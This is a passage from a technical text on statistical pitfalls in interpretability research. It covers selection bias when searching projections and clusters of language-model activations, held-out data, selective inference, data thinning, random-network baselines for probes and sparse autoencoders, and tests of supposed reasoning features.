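For 200 points of round noise, about 5% of random lines have a W below 0.32. If the points come from two clusters 64 standard deviations apart in 4,096 dimensions, about 13% of lines do. With 1,000 lines, the sampling error of the noise figure is about 0.7 percentage points, so the difference is clear. When the clusters are only 6 standard deviations apart, the share is 5% again, so a low share is no evidence against faint clusters. The analyst should also compute the share on each null data set, since unequal variances make the projections onto different lines more alike and the share vary more from one data set to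 the next. W is also lower when the projected points have a flat distribution, so the choice of null matters as much here as for the best score.

The share can also be high when different lines group the points differently, as in Boutin and Bradford's stretched box. The analyst can check for this by comparing the groupings. If two lines each show the same two clusters 2 standard deviations apart, cuts halfway between the centres put about 73% of the points on matching sides, compared with about 50% for two unrelated splits into equal halves.

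Reporting the share next to the best-score p-value shows how much the result depends on the search. If the best projection scores higher than the best from every null search while the share stays at the noise level, any groups are separated only along a few directions, and the evidence for them is only as good as the null data.

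## Whether fresh data repair the bias

An analyst who doesn't trust any null model can check the best projection on data that the search never used. These held-out data give an unbiased measure of the separation along the chosen direction. They don't make an ordinary significance test between two clusters valid, and they can't correct the direction if the search chose the wrong one.

### Measuring a frozen direction on new points

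In sample splitting, the analyst divides the points into two parts and uses one part to choose a direction. With that direction fixed, projecting the other part onto it gives an unbiased estimate of the gap between two labelled groups along that direction. In the earlier example of randomly labelled noise, the gap along the difference-of-means line was 9 on the original points but averages zero on new points.

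Sample splitting, which Neufeld and colleagues trace back to at least 1975, doesn't require the analyst to know how many directions the search tried. They point out that the ordinary confidence interval from the second part of the data is valid even after an improvised search of the first part. Plots that the analyst glanced at and closed therefore don't affect the interval's validity, as long as they showed only the first part.

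A 90% interval from held-out data keeps its 90% coverage whichever candidate wins, which a Bonferroni correction doesn't guarantee. In the simulation by Neufeld and colleagues in which only one candidate had a real effect, Bonferroni-corrected 90% intervals for the winner contained the true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when a candidate with no effect won.

Splitting the data leaves fewer points to search for a good direction and fewer to measure it in the check. The table shows both effects for two real clusters of equal size whose centres are 6 standard deviations apart in 4,096 dimensions. The analyst has 200 labelled points and fits the line through the group averages.

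| Points used to fit the line | Points held out | Gap on the fitting points | Average gap on the held-out points | Standard error of the held-out gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 14.1 | 2.5 | 0.20 |
| 150 | 50 | 12.1 | 3.0 | 0.28 |
| 180 | 20 | 11.3 | 3.2 | 0.45 |

Each held-out gap is a fair estimate of the separation along its own line, but not of the distance between the clusters, which is 6. A line fitted to so few points is far from the line through the true centres. A line fitted to all 200 points would separate new points by about 3.3, but no points would be left to confirm it.

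Splitting also discards the information that the first part could have added to the measurement. Data carving recovers some of it by measuring the effect on all the data, but comparing the result only with data sets whose first part would have led to the same choice. Neufeld and colleagues note that the calculation is often difficult and that software for it is not readily available.

The bias returns if the analyst uses the held-out scores to choose among directions. Suppose an analyst freezes 20 directions found in noise, measures each on the same 100 held-out points, and reports the one with the largest gap. Each gap has a standard error of 0.2, so the largest of 20 independent gaps averages about 0.37. The bias also returns, more slowly, if the analyst checks a score, adjusts the method and checks again. The analyst can avoid this by keeping a third part of the data and using it only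 once, as Hundia and colleagues did to report the accuracy of their steering vectors.

The held-out points must also be independent of the points used in the search. In an earlier example, a million activations from only 1,000 documents showed two false clusters. If the analyst splits the tokens at random, every document contributes to both parts, and the same false clusters reappear in the held-out tokens. They do not reappear if the analyst holds out whole documents instead.

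### Why splitting doesn't fix a test between clusters

Using the same data to choose a hypothesis and to test it is called double dipping. Neufeld and colleagues quote a complaint about it from 1949. Biologists still do it routinely when they sort cells into clusters and then test which genes differ between the clusters.

In the example from Hivert and colleagues, 200 points from one bell curve give a t-statistic of about 19 because the curve is cut in half. The upper half averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean and the lower half 0.8 below it, so the two averages are 1.6 standard deviations apart, while the standard deviation within each half is only 0.6 of the original.

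Sample splitting does not remove the bias here. The analyst could find the cut using 100 points and run the t-test on the other 100. But the new points have no cluster labels, so the analyst has to assign each one by which side of the cut it falls on, and the gap between the clusters is again 1.6. The t-statistic falls to about 13, but only because there are fewer points, and the p-value is still below 10⁻²⁰.

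The randomly labelled noise didn't have this problem because its labels came from coin tosses and so didn't depend on position. Held-out data correct the selection bias in a measured gap between groups when the labels come from outside the activations, such as whether a prompt mentions a topic, but not when the labels come from the activations themselves.

Gao, Bien and Witten (2022) demonstrated the failure on simulated data in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*. They generated 100 points in two dimensions from a single round Gaussian, clustered a training set, and assigned each test point to a cluster by a vote of the three nearest training points. They then tested for a difference between the cluster averages using only the test points. Over 2,000 data sets, the p-values were far too small.

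A different test on the held-out points can still be valid. Bradford and colleagues compare W with its value for a bell curve, which already allows for the gap of 1.6. This test assumes a shape for data without groups, so it still requires the choice of null model that splitting seemed to avoid.

### A test that allows for the clustering

Gao and colleagues use all the data both to find the clusters and to test the gap between their means, but they change the p-value. An ordinary p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the observed one when the two clusters have equal true means. Theirs is the same chance, counting only data sets in which the algorithm would have returned the same two clusters. This is an example of selective inference, which adjusts a test for the way the analyst chose the hypothesis.

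The probability depends on unknown quantities, so Gao and colleagues hold more of the data fixed until only the distance between the two cluster averages can vary. The calculation then has four steps.

1. Cluster the data and measure the distance between the averages of two clusters.
2. Imagine sliding the two clusters together or apart along the line through their averages, with all other points left in place.
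3. Find the distances at which the algorithm would still return the same two clusters.
4. Among those distances, calculate the chance of one at least as large as the observed distance, if the true means were equal.

In one example from Gao and colleagues, the observed distance is 4, and the algorithm returns the same clusters at any distance above 2.8. For common types of hierarchical clustering, which builds clusters by repeatedly merging the closest pair, quadratic inequalities exactly determine the distances at which the clusters stay the same. For other algorithms, they approximate the p-value by simulation.

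The bell curve cut in half shows why this works. Moving the halves about 0.01 standard deviations closer is typically enough to push a point across the cut, so the test compares the gap of 1.6 only with gaps above about 1.59. Among those, the probability of a gap of at least 1.6 is about 0.4, so the result is not significant. Two real clusters 6 standard deviations apart could move about one standard deviation closer before any point changed sides, and the p-value would be below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

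Gao and colleagues also ran their test on 2,000 data sets without groups, each divided into three clusters. Their test's p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be, while the ordinary test's were far too small.

The test assumes that the noise is Gaussian, varies equally in every direction and has a known standard deviation σ. For the bell curve cut in half, using a σ that is a fifth too low raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 15%, and using a third of the true σ raises it to about 72%. Overestimating σ makes the test stricter than necessary, but Gao and colleagues proved that it keeps the false alarm rate under control in large samples. Hivert and colleagues estimate σ from only the two clusters being compared, and acknowledge that this estimate can be too low when the clustering creates strong artificial differences.

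A single stretched cloud causes the same problem as a low σ, because the spread along its long axis is larger than the test assumes. Gao and colleagues give a version of the test for stretched noise, but it requires the full covariance matrix, which 200 points can't determine in 4,096 dimensions.

Holding so much of the data fixed can also make the test miss real clusters. Hivert and colleagues found that it has little power when a third cluster lies between the two being compared, even if those two are far apart. Moving the two clusters closer together would change the clustering, so the test has almost nothing to compare the gap with. Hivert and colleagues instead test each pair of neighbouring clusters on the path from one to the other and combine the p-values. Confidence intervals that rely on holding data fixed in this way can also be extremely wide when a slightly different data set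 would have led to a different choice. In a simulation by Neufeld and colleagues, they were very wide when the signal was weak, but with a strong signal the median interval was narrower than with sample splitting.

### Extensions to k-means

Yiqun Chen and Daniela Witten extended the test to k-means, as Yun and He (2024) describe in *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering*. K-means assigns points to the nearest centre, recomputes the centres and repeats. Chen and Witten count only data sets in which every point would have the same assignment as in the observed data at every step, not just at the end. This requires solving n × K × (J + 1) quadratic inequalities, where n is the number of points, K the number of clusters and J the number of steps. A computer can easily solve the 4,400 inequalities needed for 200 points, two clusters and ten steps.

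Young-Joo Yun and Rina Barber developed a version of the original test for unknown σ. Yun and He combined both lines of work to test several pairs of clusters at once. They warn that choosing which pair to test after looking at the clusters, for example by picking the closest two, is another selection that the test must account for.

The same warning applies to choices made before the clustering. If the analyst ran k-means on 22 layers and kept the layer with the clearest clusters, a test that accounts only for the k-means step is still biased. Neufeld and colleagues point out that this kind of inference requires a formal description of how the analyst chose the hypothesis, so it rarely suits an improvised search. They also found that a k-means version that tests one column at a time was surprisingly sensitive to the random seed.

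### Splitting every point in two

Sample splitting fails for clusters because the held-out points have no labels. Data thinning avoids this by dividing each point into two parts, so that both parts contain every point. For a Gaussian value X with known standard deviation σ, the analyst chooses a fraction ε between 0 and 1, draws a random number ζ with mean zero and variance ε(1 − ε)σ², and computes

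X₁ = εX + ζ and X₂ = X − X₁.

The two parts add up to X, and Neufeld and colleagues explain that they are independent. The analyst clusters the points using X₁ and gives each point's X₂ the same label. An ordinary t-test on X₂ is then valid, because the noise in X₂ had no influence on the labels. With ε = 0.5, each part has half the information, and two clusters 6 standard deviations apart in X are about 4.2 standard deviations apart in each part.

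The parts are independent only if σ is correct. Suppose the analyst splits the 200 points from one bell curve using a σ that is a fifth too low. X₁ and X₂ then have a correlation of about 0.22, and cutting X₁ at its mean gives two groups whose X₂ means differ by about 0.35 standard deviations. The typical t-statistic is 2.5, which would count as significant. In several dimensions, the random numbers must also have the same correlations between columns as the noise in the data.

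Neufeld and colleagues compared these methods on gene expression data from blood cells of known types. They first clustered 1,000 cells of a single type into two groups and tested 1,000 genes for differences between the groups. There should have been almost none, but the ordinary test's p-values were much too small. Data thinning did better, but its p-values were still too small, probably because the gene counts didn't follow the distributions it assumed. The selective test came closest to the correct result, although it performed much worse when the researchers slightly changed how they built this data set.

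When the comparison was repeated on a mixture of two cell types, all the methods recovered the types almost perfectly. The ordinary test found 800 of the 1,000 genes significant at the 1% level, and the corrected methods found between 644 and 714.

### When the search never reaches the right direction

Testing a direction on held-out data can show that it is false, but won't find a true one. Grozavescu and Girolami (2026) studied this problem in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit* for searches that minimise excess kurtosis to find two groups. In their model, the signal lies in r of the p dimensions, and the other p − r contain only Gaussian noise.

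They proved that if n is even and there are at least n − 1 noise dimensions, some pure-noise direction has a sample excess kurtosis of exactly −2, the lowest possible value. The proof solves for the weights much as Pires and Branco did. This direction is at right angles to the true one, and its excess kurtosis would be zero with unlimited data. If r is at most n − 2, no direction within the signal reaches −2. With 200 prompts, 199 noise dimensions are therefore enough for a false direction to score better than the real one, however far apart the real clusters are.

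Noise can also mislead the search when there are more points than dimensions. In simulations with up to 252 noise dimensions and 25,600 points, the lowest kurtosis that Grozavescu and Girolami found in pure noise was about

−6.4 √(m/n),

where m is the number of noise dimensions. They fitted this formula only to values above −1, since the curve flattens as it approaches −2. If the formula also holds for 4,096 noise dimensions, a search would still find a kurtosis of −1 in noise with about 165,000 points. Two equal clusters about 3.1 standard deviations apart have the same kurtosis.

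To test whether splitting the data helps, Grozavescu and Girolami started with 16 dimensions, four of which contained the signal, and added up to 240 columns of noise. The extra columns were unrelated to the groups, so they didn't affect a classifier that knew the true model. But the directions found by the unrestricted search became nearly perpendicular to the true one as the number of columns grew, and their kurtosis on held-out data stayed near zero.

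The held-out data correctly showed that the chosen directions were false, but could not improve them. The two groups in this experiment were only about 1.4 standard deviations apart, and the true direction had an excess kurtosis of −0.23. With 800 validation points, the sampling error of kurtosis is about 0.17, so a false candidate could easily look better than the true direction by chance. With 12,800 points, the error is about 0.04, and the true direction scored better than the chosen candidate. This made no difference, because the search had never included the true direction among its candidates.

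Doubling the number of points barely changed the direction the unrestricted search found. So a best direction that fails on new data doesn't show that the data have no groups. In the running example, with 200 prompts from two clusters 6 standard deviations apart, a search for the lowest kurtosis over all 4,096 dimensions would find a direction that fails on new prompts, but the first principal component would still show evidence of the clusters.

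### Searching only where the signal can be

Grozavescu and Girolami's solution is to restrict the search to the r signal dimensions when the analyst knows which they are. This costs nothing if the true direction has negative kurtosis. Suppose a direction lies at an angle θ from the signal dimensions. It is then a mixture of a signal direction with variance v and excess kurtosis κ, and a pure noise direction with variance one. Its own kurtosis is κλ², where

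λ = v cos²θ / (v cos²θ + sin²θ).

Since λ is at most 1, adding noise always moves the kurtosis closer to zero. If κ is negative, the lowest value lies within the signal dimensions, and the restricted search keeps it while removing the false minima in the noise. If κ is positive, every direction that includes some of the signal has higher kurtosis than pure noise, so a search for the lowest kurtosis favours the noise even with unlimited data. Two clusters of equal width have positive kurtosis when the smaller one contains less than about 21% of the points. A search for the lowest kurtosis is therefore unsuitable for a feature that is active on only a few prompts.

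The method also requires knowing the signal dimensions. In Grozavescu and Girolami's setting, these dimensions follow from a physical model of how an instrument turns the underlying state into measurements. Without such a model, the analyst must estimate them from the data, for instance by keeping the leading principal components.

Grozavescu and Girolami compared the difficulty of these two steps by varying the gain, which measures how strongly the instrument transmits the difference between the groups. In their theory, when the gain is small, PCA needs a number of points proportional to p/gain⁴ to capture the right direction among its leading components. Finding that direction by kurtosis within d known dimensions takes a number proportional to d/gain⁸. Halving the gain multiplies the required points by 16 for PCA and by 256 for the kurtosis search.

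The simulations partly supported this. With 4,096 points in 1,024 dimensions, the kurtosis search within the known signal dimensions needed a gain of 0.92 to succeed, whereas PCA needed 2.2. With 262,144 points in 32 dimensions, PCA needed only 0.22 and the kurtosis search needed 0.49. Knowing the signal dimensions is therefore most useful when there are few points per dimension. When there are many, PCA finds those dimensions easily, and locating the direction within them becomes the harder step.

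According to the theory, the ratio of the two required gains should grow as (n/p²) to the power 0.125. The measured exponent was 0.156, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.118 to 0.174, over 11 combinations of n and p. The theory was less accurate for d, the number of dimensions searched. The gain that the kurtosis search needs should also grow as d to the power 0.125, but the measured exponent was 0.325. Grozavescu and Girolami tested only 2 to 32 dimensions, and a power law, a logarithm and a straight line fitted the results about equally well.

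These results don't give a general rule for choosing between the methods, because the value of n at which the two required gains were equal varied with the conditions. It was about 0.6p² when the search had to come within 15 degrees of the true direction, 1.2p² for 10 degrees and 0.3p² for 20. It fell to 0.006p² when the difference between the groups was the largest source of variance. If something else causes more variance, PCA can find that first and miss the groups.

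The theory also covers only two groups and describes the exact minimum of the kurtosis, while the experiments used gradient descent from several starting points. The scaling largely disappeared when Grozavescu and Girolami measured success by how well the direction predicted each point's group instead of by its angle. When the groups overlap heavily, even the true direction classifies points little better than chance, so finding it more accurately hardly improves the predictions.

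## Which comparison to use when searching language model activations

Held-out prompts can confirm that activations form two groups, but not that the model learned to form them. Suppose half of the 200 prompts are in English and half in French. The two languages use different words, so the activations would probably fall into two groups even in a network with random weights. These groups would be more distinct than any in Gaussian noise with the same covariance, and they would appear again with new prompts. An analyst could correctly report two groups but would have no evidence that training taught the model to tell the languages apart.

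The right comparison depends on the claim. Comparing activations with Gaussian data that has the same covariance can help show that the activations form groups. To show that training produced the groups, the analyst needs activations for the same prompts from a network without that training.

### Probes on untrained networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports false correlations with film-review sentiment in an untrained BERT. Correcting for the number of tests should remove them. But a probe on the same network also beat chance in cross-validation, which scores each sentence with a probe fitted to other sentences. Neither a multiple-comparison correction nor held-out data removes this result, because the activations of an untrained network do carry information about sentiment.

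The information comes from the words. An untrained BERT gives each token a random vector of 768 numbers. Averaging these vectors over a sentence randomly projects its word counts onto 768 dimensions, which keeps much of the difference between a sentence containing "wonderful" and one containing "dull". Each layer adds its output to its input, so part of this difference survives even when the layers are random.

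The paper attributes the false correlations to estimation error, which standard statistics can fix. It attributes the probe's result to a mismatch between measurement and claim, such as treating a probe's ability to read a concept as evidence that the network computes it. This mismatch appears when an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network.

To detect such cases, the paper ranks the trained network's score among the scores of 100 randomised copies and turns the rank into a p-value, as in the best-score test. The researchers trained sentiment probes on 1,000 film-review sentences. Every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but the test could not distinguish any layer from the random copies. The later layers still trended clearly upward relative to those copies.

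Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, used 500 sentences and did best in the middle layers. Only the middle layers scored significantly higher than the random copies, and that margin was much smaller than their margin over always guessing the most common label.

The third probe used Pythia-160M, a small open language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random copies kept the trained embeddings (the learned vectors for each token) and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and this share fell to about 38% by the last layer of the random copies. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the gap was about 25 standard deviations.

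Even a gap that large could be a small improvement in prediction if the standard deviation describes how much the random copies differ from one another. A trained network is almost certainly not just another random network, so a low p-value is less informative than the size of the gain.

A high p-value also doesn't mean that a layer lacks the information being probed. The paper gives this warning about the other layers in its part-of-speech result, because much of that information is already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. A trained layer that only matches the random copies may therefore contain everything the probe found, and the model may use it. The comparison measures how much training added. The paper suggests that a label a linear probe can't read from the tokens would make a useful contrast. One example might be whether the sum in a prompt is correct.

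### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder searches for thousands of directions at once. Each feature is active on only a few tokens, so it picks out a small group of activations along one direction. Researchers often score a feature by asking a language model to describe the texts that activate it, then checking how well the description predicts where the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether these scores depend on the model being studied having learned anything.

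They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

- the trained model
- a copy with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance
- the same kind of copy, but with the trained embeddings kept
- the model as it was before training began
- a control, which was the trained model with fresh Gaussian noise in place of the embedding each time a token appeared.

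Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions, with 32 active at a time. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each SAE, then judged from each description alone whether marked tokens in a text activated the feature.

In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations were also generally much closer between the trained and random versions than between either and the control. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed with model size. In a subset of the models, training the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results.

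The control differs from the trained model only in giving a token a different vector each time. Its low score therefore suggests that the descriptions succeed largely because a token always enters the network as the same vector, which is also true of the random versions. In the fully randomised 6.9-billion-parameter model, for example, one feature was active on "Stark" in Starkville, in the name of a lighting company and in Tony Stark. It was described as a feature for people or bodies with authority over something, but it was probably just detecting the token.

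Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many different tokens activate each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens. In the random models, most features responded to only one or a few tokens, and features that covered more tokens tended to have worse descriptions. Only the trained model had features that covered many tokens and still had accurate descriptions. The comparison with a random network was therefore informative when the score measured something that training changes.

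They also explain why a random network gives an SAE so much to find. Suppose an input is x = Dz + noise, where z is a long list of mostly zero values and the columns of D are the directions of the underlying features. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W · noise.

Multiplying by W changes the directions from D to WD but leaves z the same, so the output is still a sum of a few features. Their experiments suggest that random layers can also create sparse structure. When they passed plain Gaussian data through a small random network, an SAE could reconstruct the outputs almost as sparsely as when the input was built from sparse features. They leave open whether random transformers mostly preserve the structure of the text or add to it. Either way, a random network doesn't produce data without groups.

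Heap and colleagues cite earlier studies that found clearer differences between trained and random models. In one-layer transformers, automated scores separated the two, and in work on chess, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models. They suggest that chess differs because a useful concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the data. They argue that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs find anything in trained models that is absent from random ones, but they don't claim that SAEs find no such thing.

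### Randomising the dictionary and repeating the search

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and randomised part of the SAE. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder, which holds the direction of each feature, at random values. In another, they did the same to the encoder, which determines when each feature is active. In a third, the "soft-frozen" baseline, they let the decoder directions move but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

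The soft-frozen SAEs performed nearly as well as the fully trained ones. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, they explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the fully trained SAEs, and their descriptions scored 0.87, compared with 0.90. Single features detected concepts such as sentiment or programming language with an accuracy of 0.69, compared with 0.72.

Soft-frozen SAEs can still learn a good deal, so their scores are only weak evidence that learning is unnecessary. A random direction is nearly at right angles to any particular feature, but if it can turn until its cosine with its starting point is 0.8, it can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature. Two round clusters 6 standard deviations apart along the feature would then be about 3.6 apart along the turned direction. The fully frozen versions did worse, explaining about 60% of the variance, and only about 30% of the features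 with a frozen encoder had descriptions that scored above 0.7.

The frozen encoder is more informative about searching for projections because its features are thresholds on random directions. Its best single feature still detected concepts with about 65% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such scores to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance.

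The SAE had 73,728 features in 2,304 dimensions. If the activations varied equally in every direction, the best of that many random directions would have a cosine of about 0.09 with the direction that separates a concept. Two groups 9 standard deviations apart would be about 0.8 apart on that random direction, which gives 65% accuracy. A direction that matched the concept by chance would also work on new text, so held-out accuracy wouldn't reveal that the match came from searching many random directions. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

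Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested whether repeating the search gave the same answer. They trained 96 SAEs, which differed only in their random starting weights, on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as recurring in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. Such matches are very unlikely by chance, because among 16,384 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the closest to any given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.14. The average feature recurred in about 75% of the other SAEs.

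The share of features that recurred in nearly every run was much smaller in a randomly initialised GPT-2 than in the trained one. Automated descriptions of the random network's features could still score highly, as Heap and colleagues also found in Pythia. Recurrence therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one, which the descriptions alone would not have done reliably.

The collapse is a little surprising if features in random networks mostly mark single tokens, since every run might then find the same tokens. This may be because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so an SAE with 16,384 features has to group them, and each run may group them differently. The SAEs on the largest Pythia model had about 262,000 features, more than enough to give each token its own.

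All 96 SAEs were trained on the same activations in the same order, so a false group in those activations could have appeared in every run. This limits recurrence as a test for groups. It is a minor concern with a billion tokens, but with 200 prompts, an optimiser that always reaches the best projection would return the same false direction each time. The analyst would have to repeat the search on different prompts to test that direction.

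A feature that doesn't recur may also reflect something real. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data in which 20 of the 100 true features lay in a single plane. Individual features from that plane recurred only about 25% of the time, because many sets of directions describe a plane equally well, but the SAEs still recovered much of the plane. Similarly, the directions that spanned GPT-2's unstable features in one run also accounted for most of the unstable features in another. When a chosen direction changes from run to run, the analyst should check whether the plane or larger subspace containing it stays the same.

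### What each comparison can rule out

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends choosing among several null models and reporting the choice, because each is suited to a different question. The table lists these models and the Gaussian null described earlier.

| Comparison | What it keeps | What a clearly better real result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian data with the same covariance | Variances and correlations | One stretched Gaussian cloud |
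| Shuffled labels | The activations | A line that fits chance differences between the labelled groups |
| Randomly rotated activations | All distances between points | A result that any set of axes would give |
| All weights randomised | Prompts and architecture | Groups that the text produces in any such network |
| Blocks randomised, embeddings kept | Prompts, architecture and token vectors | Groups already present in the token vectors |
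| One block re-initialised | The rest of the trained network | Groups that form without that block's training |
| Earlier checkpoint | Prompts, architecture and training so far | Groups that early training is enough to produce |

Shuffling the labels reveals the gap of 9 standard deviations that the difference-of-means line produces from noise. It doesn't reveal the problem with the probe on the untrained BERT, because the relation between sentiment and words is real, and shuffling removes it too. Shuffling also requires labels, so it can't be used to check a search for unlabelled clusters.

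A random rotation is a useful comparison only when the claim concerns particular axes. It changes the value of every neuron but not the distances between points, so k-means and a search over every direction give the same result before and after, and the p-value is 1. Suppose instead that one neuron out of 4,096 separates two clusters by 6 standard deviations and the data are otherwise round. After a random rotation, the best of the 4,096 new axes would typically separate them by only about 0.4 standard deviations, so the result depends on that neuron.

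Results from re-initialising a single block are harder to interpret. If the groups disappear, the block may have created them, or the later blocks may have failed because they received inputs unlike any from training. If the groups remain, other parts of the network may have compensated. The paper cites work on this "hydra effect", in which removing a component leaves behaviour unchanged because redundant pathways take over.

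An analyst can use checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved partway through training, to find out when the groups appeared. If the groups are already clear before the model can do a task, they can't be enough for the model to do it.

Heap and colleagues found that networks whose weights were replaced with noise matched to the trained weights resembled the trained model more closely than the network from before training did, especially in the size of the SAE features' activations. They suspect this is because training changes the overall size of the weights, and the matched noise keeps the trained size. An analyst who compares the trained model only with the network from before training may mistake that change in size for learned structure.

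Activations from a random network usually have a different covariance from those of the trained network. Training may stretch the activations without splitting them into groups, and stretching alone is enough to lower the two-means index. An analyst who claims that training produced separate groups therefore needs both the Gaussian comparison and the random-network comparison.

For the table of 200 prompts, the second comparison would mean running the same prompts through, say, 99 randomised copies of Llama-3.1-8B and repeating the whole search on each copy's activations. As with Gaussian null data, this works only if the search doesn't cover every direction.

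According to the paper, several of these nulls require a single forward pass or less. SAEs take much more compute, because the analyst has to train a new one for each network. Korznikov and colleagues report about 12 hours per SAE on one GPU, so training SAEs for 20 null networks, enough for a p-value below 0.05, would take about ten days on that GPU.

### Objections to the statistical approach

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many proposed fixes for these failures, such as limiting a probe's complexity or comparing SAEs with random baselines, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced case by case. This is its response to some researchers' expectation that better methods will fix the failures without a general statistical framework. The recurrence measure from Gerasimov and colleagues is also a statistical remedy introduced for a particular case.

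Others hold that a network implements one particular algorithm, which interpretability should discover. The paper doesn't reject this view, but argues that the evidence must then single out one algorithm, and often it doesn't. In its example, two internal nodes, A and B, both copy the same binary input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. An explanation that uses only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that uses only B. The two are equally simple, so a preference for simple explanations doesn't help choose between them.

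Comparing the explanations with a random network wouldn't distinguish them either, since both would do equally well. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 does, because the network then outputs 1 while the explanation that uses only B predicts 0. Directions in activation space have the same ambiguity. For 200 labelled prompts in 4,096 dimensions, infinitely many directions separate the labels perfectly, and choosing the one with the widest margin doesn't show that the model uses it.

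A fourth view treats explanations as descriptive statistics of the network, with no causal claims. The paper accepts this view for claims about what the activations look like, which would include a report that they form two groups, but not for claims that a component carries out some step of the computation, because testing those requires intervening on the network.

The paper exempts exploratory work that only generates hypotheses, much as Jones and Sibson did for projection pursuit. It also exempts studies of what people understand from an explanation.

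Finally, engineers may care only whether an explanation is useful. The paper also aims for useful explanations, but it argues that a benchmark of usefulness can still produce false findings if it has no null model or measure of uncertainty. For example, the probe on the untrained BERT would be somewhat useful for sorting film reviews, but a classifier that counted words could probably do the same job without a network.

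## Whether selected features and directions hold up under intervention

Many interpretability researchers trust an experiment on the model more than a corrected p-value. If a direction represents refusal, removing it from the activations should make the model stop refusing. Removing a direction that separates a sample of 200 prompts only by chance should do little, however many directions the search tried. The experiment also tests whether the model uses the direction, which analyzing fixed activations cannot do.

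The argument assumes that the analyst fixed the direction before intervening. In practice, researchers often choose it from the thousands of features in a sparse autoencoder, each of which is a projection. They score every feature against a behaviour, then steer the model with the few that score best. But the number of features is known, so the usual corrections for multiple comparisons are easy to apply.

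### Reasoning features that respond to words

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied such corrections and then tested what activates the surviving features. They compared 1,000 passages of written-out reasoning, such as worked solutions to maths problems, with 1,000 passages of web text, all cut to 64 tokens. A feature's score for a passage was its highest activation on any token. A feature qualified if the gap between its average scores on the two sets was at least 0.3 standard deviations (Cohen's d), its Bonferroni-corrected p-value was at most 0.01 and its AUC was at least 0.6. For each combination of model, layer and reasoning corpus, they kept up to 100 qualifying features with the largest d.

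The gaps in these features are too large to be explained by chance. Among 16,384 features unrelated to reasoning, the largest d would typically be about 0.18, while the selected features averaged between 0.68 and 1.04 in the 14 main combinations. New passages from the same two sources would almost certainly show the same gaps.

But the two sources differ in more than reasoning. Phrases such as "wait" and "let's" are more common in worked solutions than in web text. Ma and colleagues therefore took the tokens that most activated each feature and inserted a few of them into web passages. This raised the scores of 45% to 90% of the features by at least 0.2 standard deviations in the main combinations, and of as few as 43% in the older Gemma 2 models.

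Each feature's result is the largest effect among eight ways of inserting the tokens, so it is also subject to selection bias. The bias matters little here, because with 500 passages in each condition, a feature unaffected by the inserted tokens would have less than a 1% chance of reaching 0.2 in any of the eight. A more serious problem is that 0.2 is small compared with the original gaps. Between 23% and 66% of the features rose by at least 0.8, and for these, inserting a few words produced about as large a gap as real reasoning did.

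Features that didn't respond to inserted tokens went through another test. Google's language model Gemini 3 Pro guessed what activated each feature, then wrote non-reasoning passages meant to activate it and paraphrases of reasoning passages meant not to. One feature was strongly active on directions for tourists visiting a ruined temple because they followed the pattern "To reach … first need to". None of the 248 features in this test met the paper's definition of a reasoning feature.

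The search for counterexamples also has a selection effect, but one that makes features look worse. Gemini could write up to 50 passages of each type for a feature, and the search could stop after three successes of each type. A feature that tracked reasoning but missed a random 10% of paraphrases would fail on at least three out of 50 about 89% of the time. However, of the 153 features for which Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds, three-quarters needed at most two rounds, or ten passages of each type. The imperfect feature would fail at least three times in ten only about 7% of the time, so most of the features they tested were probably much worse than that. The result would be more convincing if a feature known to track reasoning had passed the same test.

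Ma and colleagues also explain why SAE training may favour words over reasoning. In their model, an activation is the sum of a cue, which has a fixed direction, and a reasoning component, which spreads randomly across many other directions. The SAE's sparsity penalty shrinks every coefficient by a fixed amount and sets any smaller coefficient to zero. Suppose both parts have length 1, the reasoning part spreads over 100 directions, and the penalty subtracts 0.25. The cue keeps 75% of its length, but the reasoning coefficients are typically only about 0.1 each, so nearly all become zero and about 0.2% of that part's squared length survives. The list of projections may therefore favour cues before the analyst selects any. The model describes an idealised dictionary, though, not how a real SAE learns one.

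### Testing features against decoys

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) corrects for the number of features with knockoffs, synthetic decoys that imitate the real features. The method limits the false discovery rate to a chosen level. Enkhbayar applied it to a sparse autoencoder on Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labeled positive or negative.

1. Keep the 512 most active of the SAE's 32,768 features, without looking at the labels.
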